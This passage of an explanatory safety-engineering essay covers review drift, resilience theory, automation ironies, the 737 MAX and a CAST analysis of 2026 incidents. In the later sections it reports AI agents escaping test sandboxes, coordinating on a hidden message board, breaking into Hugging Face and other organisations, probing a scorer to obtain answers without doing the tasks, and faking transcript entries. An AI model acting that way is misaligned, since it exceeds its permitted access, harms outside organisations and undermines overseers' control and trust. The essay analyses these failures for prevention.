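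There is better evidence that reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly over all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for AI-written code changes and to 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit almost three times as much code as before. The extra code would have caused a drop of about this size even if reviewers had written as many comments as they used to, so they may not have become less diligent.

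### What a steady revert rate can miss

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. At He and colleagues' company, the share of requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse. The evidence supports this, because reverts would probably have risen if the company had started merging large amounts of obviously broken code.

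They are right not to claim more, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, and people were looking at less of the code. The share of reverts can also stay flat while their number grows. They estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all requests rose 1.8 times. The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality because the company had changed the review process that decides what gets merged.

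Developers often correct a mistake with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts a revert only if a later request has "revert" in its title, refers to the original change and appears within 30 days of the merge, so it would miss a correction called "fix login" or a problem found after two months.

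Rare but serious mistakes hardly affect the revert rate. If one change in 20,000 disabled a safeguard, the company's 196,212 requests would include about ten of them. Ten extra reverts would be hard to notice among the ordinary ones, and the changes might cause no visible trouble until the company needed the safeguard.

The steady revert rate therefore has two possible explanations. Human review may have caught few faults that automated review misses, in which case the company lost almost nothing by reducing it. Or human review may have provided a safety margin that the company has used up but not yet needed, much as NASA used up its margin while the secondary O-rings held. Outcome data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The company could learn more by planting known faults in a copy of its code and comparing how many the human and automated reviewers catch.

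### Indicators of drift

Making the boundary visible, as Rasmussen advised, requires measures that change before an accident happens. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several for coding agents, including the first, third and fourth in this table. The table's other measures follow from He and colleagues' measurements and from the planted-fault test.

| Indicator | Sign of drift | How it can mislead |
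|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer | The load keeps growing | Two reviewers with the same load may differ in care |
| Share of changes with a written human comment | The share falls | Reviewers can add empty comments |
| Number and age of exceptions to access rules | Temporary exceptions become permanent | Many new exceptions lower the average age |
| Time from alert to action | Responses get slower | Deleting a difficult alert rule improves the average |
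| Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | The share falls | The test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant |

A company should compare these figures with the values it assumed in its safety case, and not only with last month's. If the load per reviewer grows by 6% a month, it doubles in a year, although no single monthly report shows an alarming rise. Without the comparison to the safety case, the company could gradually come to accept worsening figures, as happened with the O-ring damage.

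Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures do not prove that people understand the code. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must answer without help from AI. If the team fails, the company would pause any release that depends on the work. If people cannot explain a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they cannot explain, but if they cannot explain 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. No company has yet tried the idea, and auditors with the necessary expertise are scarce.

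Someone must also have the power to act on the indicators. NASA had a system for tracking anomalies before it lost Columbia, but its safety offices got their funding from the activities they oversaw. A company could decide in advance that its agents must slow down when the load per reviewer passes a set limit, and have someone who isn't responsible for the output target decide on exceptions. It should also count those exceptions, since NASA accepted the damaged O-rings by granting waivers.

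## How people and automation handle surprise

A company can track drift only with measures chosen in advance, and its staff will eventually face an event that none of those measures covers. The blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that when a failure is completely new, the operators have to work out what to do on the spot and then change the system so that it works again. Resilience engineers study how people do this and whether automation helps or hinders them.

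### Limits, saturation and neighbours

David Woods set out his theory of graceful extensibility in 2018. He starts from the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, a 2020 blog post, says that both assumptions sound banal but that designers often ignore them.

Woods derives ten general statements from these assumptions and calls them proto-theorems. A system consists of many units that can adapt, such as a nurse, a ward or a whole hospital. Each unit can handle only a limited range of demands. As demand grows, the unit uses up its remaining room to respond, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit with no room left is saturated, and a little more demand can make it fail suddenly. Every unit will reach its limit at some point, so it needs neighbouring units that can lend it capacity.

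An emergency department that fills up shows why the last part of the range is so dangerous. Suppose the department can treat four patients an hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals and treatment times, the average time a patient spends there, in hours, is

1/(4 − arrivals per hour).

| Patients arriving per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the department |
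|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours |

Going from 3 patients an hour to 3.8 adds about a quarter to the load but makes the average stay five times as long. A manager who has only seen the department at 75% of capacity would not expect this. By the same formula, if a neighbouring hospital takes 0.8 patients an hour, the average stay eventually falls from five hours back to one.

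Help has to come early, because a full hospital department has to clear its backlog while new patients keep arriving. Fire commanders face the same problem, so they hold a crew in reserve and call for more before they are sure they need them. If they waited until they were sure, the extra crews would arrive too late.

Neighbouring units can also make things worse. A hospital ward that refuses patients from the emergency department protects its own beds, but if every ward does this, patients who should have moved to a ward fill the emergency department and ambulances queue outside. Woods calls this working at cross-purposes, where each unit adapts well by its own standards but the hospital as a whole copes badly.

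A manager who removes spare beds and nurses saves money but brings the department closer to saturation on a bad night. Woods (2019) describes this spare capacity as a preparatory investment. It is hard to defend in a budget meeting because spare staff look like waste until they are needed.

The abstract of a plenary lecture for the IEEE Control Systems Society applies the theory to all adaptive systems at all scales, including biological ones. This breadth makes it hard to test, since anyone can say after a collapse that the system lacked extensibility. A hospital also can't use it to calculate how many spare nurses to employ. The queue formula gives a rough answer for ordinary variation, but not for the arrival of eighty poisoned people from a factory.

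### Hollnagel, Leveson and the missing trials

Erik Hollnagel offers a more practical checklist of four abilities that he argues a resilient organisation needs: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. An emergency department responds when it calls in staff from other wards, and it monitors when somebody watches how fast the queue is growing. It learns if the staff discuss what worked on a busy night as well as what went wrong. It anticipates when it looks further ahead, for example by asking who will be able to sort patients by hand in five years. The abilities depend on each other, so a department that responds well but monitors badly will call for help when it is already full.

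These abilities fit Hollnagel's wider argument for Safety-II, which he presents as a complement to Safety-I, not a replacement. If one operation in 10,000 goes wrong, a Safety-I investigator studies that one, while Hollnagel wants people to learn from the other 9,999 as well. If those successes depend on everyday adjustments, as he argues, a manager who enforces procedures too strictly may make the work less safe.

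Nancy Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, makes designers responsible for controlling hazards and for giving operators the flexibility to handle surprises. In practice, Safety-II and Safety-III disagree about who should do most of the adapting. Suppose nurses correct twenty wrong ranks from the triage tool every night and no patient is harmed. A follower of Safety-II could admire the nurses, whereas Leveson would want the designers to fix the tool. Leveson's answer is better here, and Woods's theory helps explain why, since the corrections use up capacity that the nurses will need on a bad night. But the designers will not learn about the corrections unless somebody studies the nights when nothing went wrong.

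Hardly any controlled evidence shows that resilience programmes reduce accidents. Researchers in the field mostly interview people, observe them at work and reconstruct particular events. They rarely compare accident rates in organisations that adopted a programme with rates in similar organisations that did not.

Such a trial would have to be large. If hospitals average two serious accidents a year and a programme prevents a quarter of them, researchers would need about 110 hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For a disaster that each hospital suffers once a century, they would need about 22,000 in each group. Researchers can instead test whether trained staff notice problems sooner in a simulator, but a faster response in a drill may not mean fewer accidents on the ward. The case for resilience programmes therefore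 rests mainly on plausible reasoning and case studies, and a hospital should not give up a working interlock in exchange for one.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A person's ability to handle surprise also depends on the work that automation leaves them. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

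Operators have to take over when the automation fails, but those who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill to do it and their sense of what the plant is doing. Automation usually fails because conditions are abnormal, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also saw problems with asking people to monitor automation. She pointed to research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator must also judge whether the automation is making good decisions, although the designers may have installed it because it decides better than the operator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

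Evidence from aviation partly supports her argument. Researchers for the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, and concluded that its high reliability made it harder to monitor. They had little more than anecdotal evidence on whether crews were losing their manual skills. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*, reports that airlines expected crews to take over when automation failed but gave them little practice in flying by hand. According to ICAO, automation may also reduce the workload in quiet phases of a flight and add to it when time is short.

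None of this means that automation has made flying more dangerous. In his dissertation, *Aircraft automation and human performance*, Hörhager (2025) examined 496 incidents that aviation staff reported to a NASA safety database. He notes that pilots mostly think well of automation and that accident rates have fallen, but also that automation can increase mental workload and reduce awareness in critical situations. Because the sample contains only voluntarily reported incidents, it can show how things go wrong but not how often.

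### Eighteen incidents and accidents

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* suggests that a breakdown in coordination between pilots and automation can cause accidents that people tend to blame on one or the other. Rayo and colleagues looked for such breakdowns in a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, summarised in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). Using automation-centred process tracing, they followed what the automation did in each event and traced how a mismatch developed between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how it was resolved if it was.

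Automation sometimes counteracted or overruled pilots trying to fix a worsening situation. One automated system could also hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Automatic safeguards against failed automation sometimes failed too. Missed faults delayed the crew's diagnosis, and false alerts could prompt the wrong response.

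Hidden links between automated systems can create a single point of failure even when designers have built in backups, as happened when a Boeing 737-800 crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autopilot was using the right-hand one, which worked. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, was using the left-hand one, which wrongly showed a height of minus eight feet, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle as if the aircraft were landing. The autopilot raised the nose to hold the approach path while the speed fell, and the aircraft stalled.

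A pilot who knew the aircraft had two altimeters might reasonably have thought it could fly safely with one broken. The crew were supposed to be another safeguard, since they could see their speed. But SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, which cites this accident, explains that pilots who always fly with the autothrottle on can quickly lose the habit of checking their speed. The autothrottle, which acted on the wrong height, had probably also made the crew less likely to notice its mistakes.

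Rayo and colleagues found that crews struggled to keep track of their automation's configuration, meaning which systems were on and what each one controlled. Crews could be unsure who or what had authority over a function, and the automation sometimes changed its configuration without a clear indication to the crew. Control then passed to the pilots late and abruptly. Crews could miss the alert they needed when there were too many others, and some faults appeared in phases of flight that left little time to think.

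Eighteen selected events cannot show how often any of this happens. They also include cases where people succeeded, and one of the study's themes is that crews are central to resolving such problems, usually by reconfiguring the automation. The US government's Volpe Center found from data on normal flights that pilots regularly encounter system failures and systems that do not work as expected, which gives them practice at something like this.

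### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automation worked against the crew on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines created extra lift that could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

According to Lala (2019), each MCAS activation moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, by about 2.5 degrees (0.27 degrees a second for 9.3 seconds). Pilots could move it back with switches on their control columns. But if the sensor still indicated too steep an angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

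This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was level enough to be safe, but the sensor reading was wrong. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew were fighting a system they did not know existed. Woods compares such automation to the "literal-minded" machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950, which act correctly for the world in their model even when the real world is different.

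Boeing had counted on the pilots as a safeguard, assuming they would recognise the problem and respond correctly. American accident investigators questioned that assumption in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's engineers had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they had not simulated the broken sensor. In a real aircraft, the broken sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude. Neither the tests nor the safety assessment covered the combined effect of these warnings on the pilots, as KALW (2019) reported. The same broken sensor that activated MCAS also set off the false warnings that made it harder for the pilots to stop it.

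After the first crash, Boeing told crews to switch off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and turn a wheel by hand instead. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the motor on 10 March 2019, but at their speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots could stop MCAS only by giving up the motor they needed to recover. They switched the motor back on, which also restored MCAS, and it pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

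Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) includes reliance on a single sensor among them, and Business Jet Traveler's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* adds weak oversight by US regulators, poor coordination between the pilots and maintenance lapses. Comparing both sensors would have been a simple improvement, but it would not have told the crew what MCAS was or given them a better way to stop it.

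The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. Their written report left out the stall warning and what they had done to regain control. In the dispute between Hollnagel and Leveson, Hollnagel would want to know how that crew succeeded, while Leveson would see a hazard that nobody had removed. Either view would have justified asking the crew more questions before the aircraft flew again.

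### People who supervise AI agents

Woods believes AI developers are repeating these mistakes on a larger scale. In his December 2025 presentation, he called the current course a race "toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". He argues that developers overestimate their algorithms and underestimate how often exceptions occur in the real world. He also argues that more capable agents will do more harm when they misbehave. He wants developers to test how well people and agents coordinate when something disrupts their work. He also wants diagrams of what each agent will do next, though he acknowledges that only custom examples exist.

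This is an expert's judgement, which he supports mainly with theory, examples from aviation, and outages such as the one at AWS. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because pilots cannot stop in mid-air to think, while a coding agent can usually wait for an answer. But the accidents suggest what a supervisor needs to be a real safeguard.

The supervisor needs time to understand the problem, and she can run out of it quickly. Suppose each AI agent in a hospital raises one question an hour, and a supervisor takes five minutes on average to understand and answer it. She can then handle twelve questions an hour. By the queue formula, the average time from question to answer is ten minutes with six agents but an hour with eleven. If a fault in the shared patient record makes every agent raise a question at once, she falls behind when the hospital most needs her judgement. A second supervisor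 who normally does other work could help, as long as that supervisor can find out what is happening without relying on the same record.

She also needs the authority to stop some actions without stopping everything. If a hospital's only control is a switch that stops all its agents, she is in the same position as the Ethiopian crew, because stopping a faulty pharmacy agent would also stop the agents that warn about deteriorating patients. It would be better to let her block one kind of action, such as cancelling a drug, and leave the rest running. The agents must also respond to correction, unlike those in AI Village that kept searching for the invented contact list.

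Practice without the tool is the remedy for Bainbridge's ironies, but patients may wait longer while nurses sort them by hand. The hospital could reduce this delay by having nurses rank some patients before they see the tool's rank. This maintains their skill and avoids the anchoring that may affect code reviewers who read an agent's explanation first. It also produces a record of disagreements, which the hospital can later check to see whether the nurse or the tool was right.

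Finally, supervisors need warnings before the automation reaches its limits. An autopilot can compensate for a growing problem until it has to disconnect, leaving the crew to take over when the problem is at its worst. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that crews need to understand what automation is doing even when it performs as designed. For an AI agent, useful warnings might include a rising number of retries, missing records or patients unlike those in the training data. Other software should calculate these, because an agent that misjudges its situation may report no problems. The warnings also have to be rare enough that supervisors don't learn to ignore them, as operators did with the Therac-25's malfunction messages.

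Few studies have directly measured how well people supervise AI. In one study that Woods reports, AI support helped or harmed people's performance depending on how difficult the problems were, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. The growing load on code reviewers suggests that supervisors are already short of time.

A mixed result like this matters because a tool can improve people's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors. Suppose nurses working alone judge 80% of cases correctly. With the triage tool's advice, they judge 90% correctly when the tool is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the tool is wrong in a tenth of cases, the nurses' overall score rises to 86%, and the hospital will probably consider the tool a success. Yet in the cases where the tool is wrong, which the nurses are there to catch, they now miss half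 instead of a fifth. If an unfamiliar illness makes the tool wrong in more than a quarter of cases, the nurses would do better without it. To find this out in advance, the hospital would have to test nurses with and without the tool on cases it is known to get wrong.

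## Investigating accidents: the AI agent breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents that AI developers were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Like a hospital that tests its nurses, developers can find some weaknesses in advance but discover others only after something goes wrong. What they learn then depends on how they investigate.

### Hindsight, blame and the single root cause

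Suppose the triage tool gives a dying man a low rank and a nurse accepts it. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the clues she missed. But she may have seen forty patients with the same clues that month, all of whom were fine. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, an Ecosyste.ms page with a summary of Leveson's handbook on accident analysis, treats phrases like "should have" as a warning sign. Such phrases describe what someone did not do but don't explain why she acted as she did.

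MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describes a related trap, "root cause seduction". Finding one cause, usually an operator's mistake or a broken part, gives people an illusion of control. They fix that symptom, but the process that produced it goes on to produce others. If the hospital retrains the nurse but leaves the shift short-staffed, another nurse will probably make the same mistake.

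Blame also makes people hide what investigators need to know. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

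The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and is separate from the regulator, the FAA. The separation matters because a regulator may have contributed to the accident, as investigators found after the Lion Air crash.

### CAST step by step

CAST is the companion to STPA, and a company that has already used STPA has a head start, because Mylius notes that both methods use the same kind of control structure. CAST has five steps:

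1. Assemble the basic facts: the loss, the hazard behind it, the constraint that was meant to prevent it, and the events, described without blame.
2. Draw the control structure that existed to enforce the constraint.
3. For each part of the structure, find out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure on budgets.
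5. Recommend changes, give each one an owner, and check later whether it worked.

Comair Flight 5191 shows how much the third step can add. On 27 August 2006, the crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short for the aircraft, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Nothing on the aircraft was broken. An investigator could have stopped at the finding that the pilots had not checked their compass heading against the runway's.

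Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, applied CAST. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's account of his analysis, construction had changed the route to the runway and the crew's airport chart was out of date. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but the airline left it out of the crew's flight papers. A single controller was handling both tower and radar, because the guidance requiring two people was only verbal and managers took it for a preference. The airport had passed its last three inspections. Its managers expected pilots to report confusing signs but had set up no way for them to do so.

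Leveson reports that Nelson found the NTSB's report too narrow because it made no recommendations to correct this control structure. She cites other comparisons in which her approach found organisational causes that older methods missed. Two of the three comparisons she describes are master's theses, and none tests whether finding more causes led to fewer accidents. CAST also has no natural stopping point, because investigators can keep moving up to the next level of management. Its main benefit is making investigators ask about people who were nowhere near the accident.

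### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

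For CAST's first step, the loss was unauthorised access to systems, including private code and credentials, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hazard was that an agent under test could reach computers outside the test. This timeline comes from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents that lack files for their tasks leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some have reached the internet, and an internal team notices. |
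| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store. An alert leads responders to the tests, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | The store fails under the agents' activity. Responders find the compromise and rebuild the store, and the tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
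| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. This conclusion is accurate, but a timeline like this one encourages hindsight bias because it leaves out every other alert the responders handled in those weeks. An investigator using CAST would ask what the warnings looked like to the people who received them.

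### What people relied on and what they could not see

OpenAI's report contains enough detail for a partial version of the second and third steps.

| Part of the system | What people relied on it for | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package store | Supplying software without open internet access | Agents used it to reach each other and the internet | Many agents shared one account, and OpenAI had weighed security against usefulness by its understanding of the threat at the time |
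| On-call staff, 27 June | Stopping a dangerous test | They let the run continue | OpenAI does not give their reasons |
| Leaders of incident response, 5–6 July | Understanding the compromise before tests resumed | The tests resumed on 7 July | The message board and its significance were not apparent to them |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Revealing unsafe plans | It did not cover these tests | OpenAI had aimed it mainly at agents used for internal coding |

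The safeguards that separated the agents from each other and from the internet both depended on the package store, so they failed together. Designers had also removed the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, which left little other protection if the sandbox failed.

The missing feedback was inside the company. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and the 27 June responders saw it again. Yet eight days later, the leaders assessing the damage still did not understand that agents were working together. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software. Their repairs closed the known routes through that software, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

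The team that noticed the activity in May, the on-call staff in June, or whoever approved the restart in July could therefore have prevented the breach. The on-call staff had the clearest chance, since they were dealing with a live alert and had traced it to the right test. We do not know whether they thought it was their role to stop the test. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause an activity or approve restarting it, which suggests that these rules were unclear at the time.

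CAST also applies to the agents, which were acting on a model of their situation. No AI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Training had also sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended.

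Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had soon worked out a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. The agents did not use it because they believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' motive to learn about the scorer.

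### What outsiders could confirm

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Their study and Hugging Face's inquiry provide an outside check on some of OpenAI's claims.

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside check |
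|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI | Hugging Face investigated the break-in itself |
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Their own analysis, but of records that OpenAI supplied |
| On-call staff let a test continue after the June alert | OpenAI | None, because the outside investigation did not cover the company's response |
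| Monitoring now in use would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | OpenAI | None, for the same reason |

Hugging Face's evidence is the most independent. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's inquiry told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been finding out what it could do.

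The METR and Redwood investigation was only partly independent. Its members took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions about the agents. It could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, which are the subjects a CAST analysis would mostly examine.

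Their evidence also had a shared weakness. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

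These limits exist partly because OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily. When they pointed out gaps, it twice invited them back and provided more data. The investigators admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from granting similar access. The NTSB does not have this worry, because it can legally demand evidence and decides for itself what to investigate. METR had earlier proposed a broader inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess the planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

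### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a shared evaluator

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A spot check of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

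All of these figures come from Anthropic. It stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the incidents the next day. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed either.

Anthropic's breaches had different causes from OpenAI's. Anthropic's tests ran in an outside evaluator's environment, which was misconfigured and gave the models unintended internet access. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* adds that all three models took the real systems for part of a simulation. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Training models to respect limits might have helped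 in OpenAI's case, but it would have done less for Anthropic's models, which thought they were within their limits.

Meta disclosed a test incident in August and Google disclosed one in September, and both identified Irregular as the evaluator. Anthropic also names Irregular as its evaluation partner. The shared supplier is an obvious candidate for a common cause, but its involvement alone does not establish one. If the three companies' tests used the same faulty configuration, a single repair at Irregular would protect them all. If each test had a different fault, the common cause would be an earlier failure, perhaps in how Irregular checks its environments or in how its customers check Irregular. Investigators would need to compare the configurations and dates from all three companies, which no one company can do alone.

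The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own research environment, not with Irregular. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate.

OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off safeguards to measure what their models could do, and Anthropic's tests also ran without its usual monitoring for misuse. Removing filters makes sense because a test that a filter blocks reveals little about the model. That reason does not apply to monitoring, since people can watch a test without interfering with it. A test with fewer safeguards also needs closer monitoring.

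### Whether the repairs changed the system

Leveson offers a way to judge corrective actions. An organisation with a "fixing orientation" removes the flaw it has found, while one with a "learning orientation" also asks what allowed the flaw to exist and whether the same process has created others.

OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were of the first kind. The company removed the shared account from new workloads and blocked the routes that agents had used. The repairs were sensible and quick, but they were based on the assumption that the danger lay in particular software flaws, and they left the impossible tasks and the persistent model in place.

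After 20 July the company also disabled ExploitGym, cut the agents off from the package store and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In August it paused some other training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Pauses prevent harm while they last, so their long-term value depends on what changes before work resumes. OpenAI's plan contains changes of both kinds:

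- **Containment:** high-risk work gets two separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service no longer opens the way out.
- **Feedback:** monitors read agents' reasoning during training and tests as well as internal coding, and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts.
- **Authority:** the 30-minute limit on investigating serious alerts makes pausing the default.
- **Training:** OpenAI intends to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in tasks and to set thresholds for intervening.

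The feedback and authority changes matter most because they address the gaps of 27 June and 7 July. On-call staff now need a reason to let a suspicious test continue, whereas before they apparently needed a reason to stop it. But much of the plan was still in development in August, and the monitors' value depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning.

The first hard test came within a month. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run again got past network restrictions and reached an outside service, so the containment changes had not closed off every route. This time OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other tool-using work with its most capable models, although only one run had failed. In June it had not stopped even the run that set off the alert.

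Changes in the following weeks reached higher levels of the control structure. OpenAI dropped the planned release of its Astra 6.1 model, and by November it had introduced safety cases, reviews before internal use and outside evaluators. These steps change the system because they change who can object and when. Whether they work will depend on how OpenAI responds to the next ambiguous alert when a release date is close and nobody has yet been harmed.

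Anthropic's changes are harder to judge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also lists stronger security protocols and organisational changes. Anthropic said publicly that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right attitude, because a company that relies on an evaluator's sandbox still needs its own way to check that the sandbox is closed. The most useful evidence that the system has changed would be Anthropic noticing escapes sooner than it noticed the earliest incident, which took three months.

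### Reporting duties compared with aviation's

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to classify the causes of AI failures in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They had to infer many of the causes from public accounts because no law required companies to report incidents and include an analysis. Governments have since introduced some reporting requirements.

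| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents, including some in which nobody is hurt | Immediately |
| California | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most capable models | 72 hours |
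| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

Aviation and AI reporting rules differ more in what follows a report than in their deadlines. A report to the NTSB can start an investigation by people who do not work for the airline. None of the three AI laws creates a comparable body, so the developer usually remains the main investigator of its own accident. AI also has no equivalent of ASRS that would let an engineer report a worrying test to someone other than her employer and expect protection from punishment.

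The triggers are also narrower. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so in California it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether they did is arguable, because they tried to fool an automated scorer but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool people.

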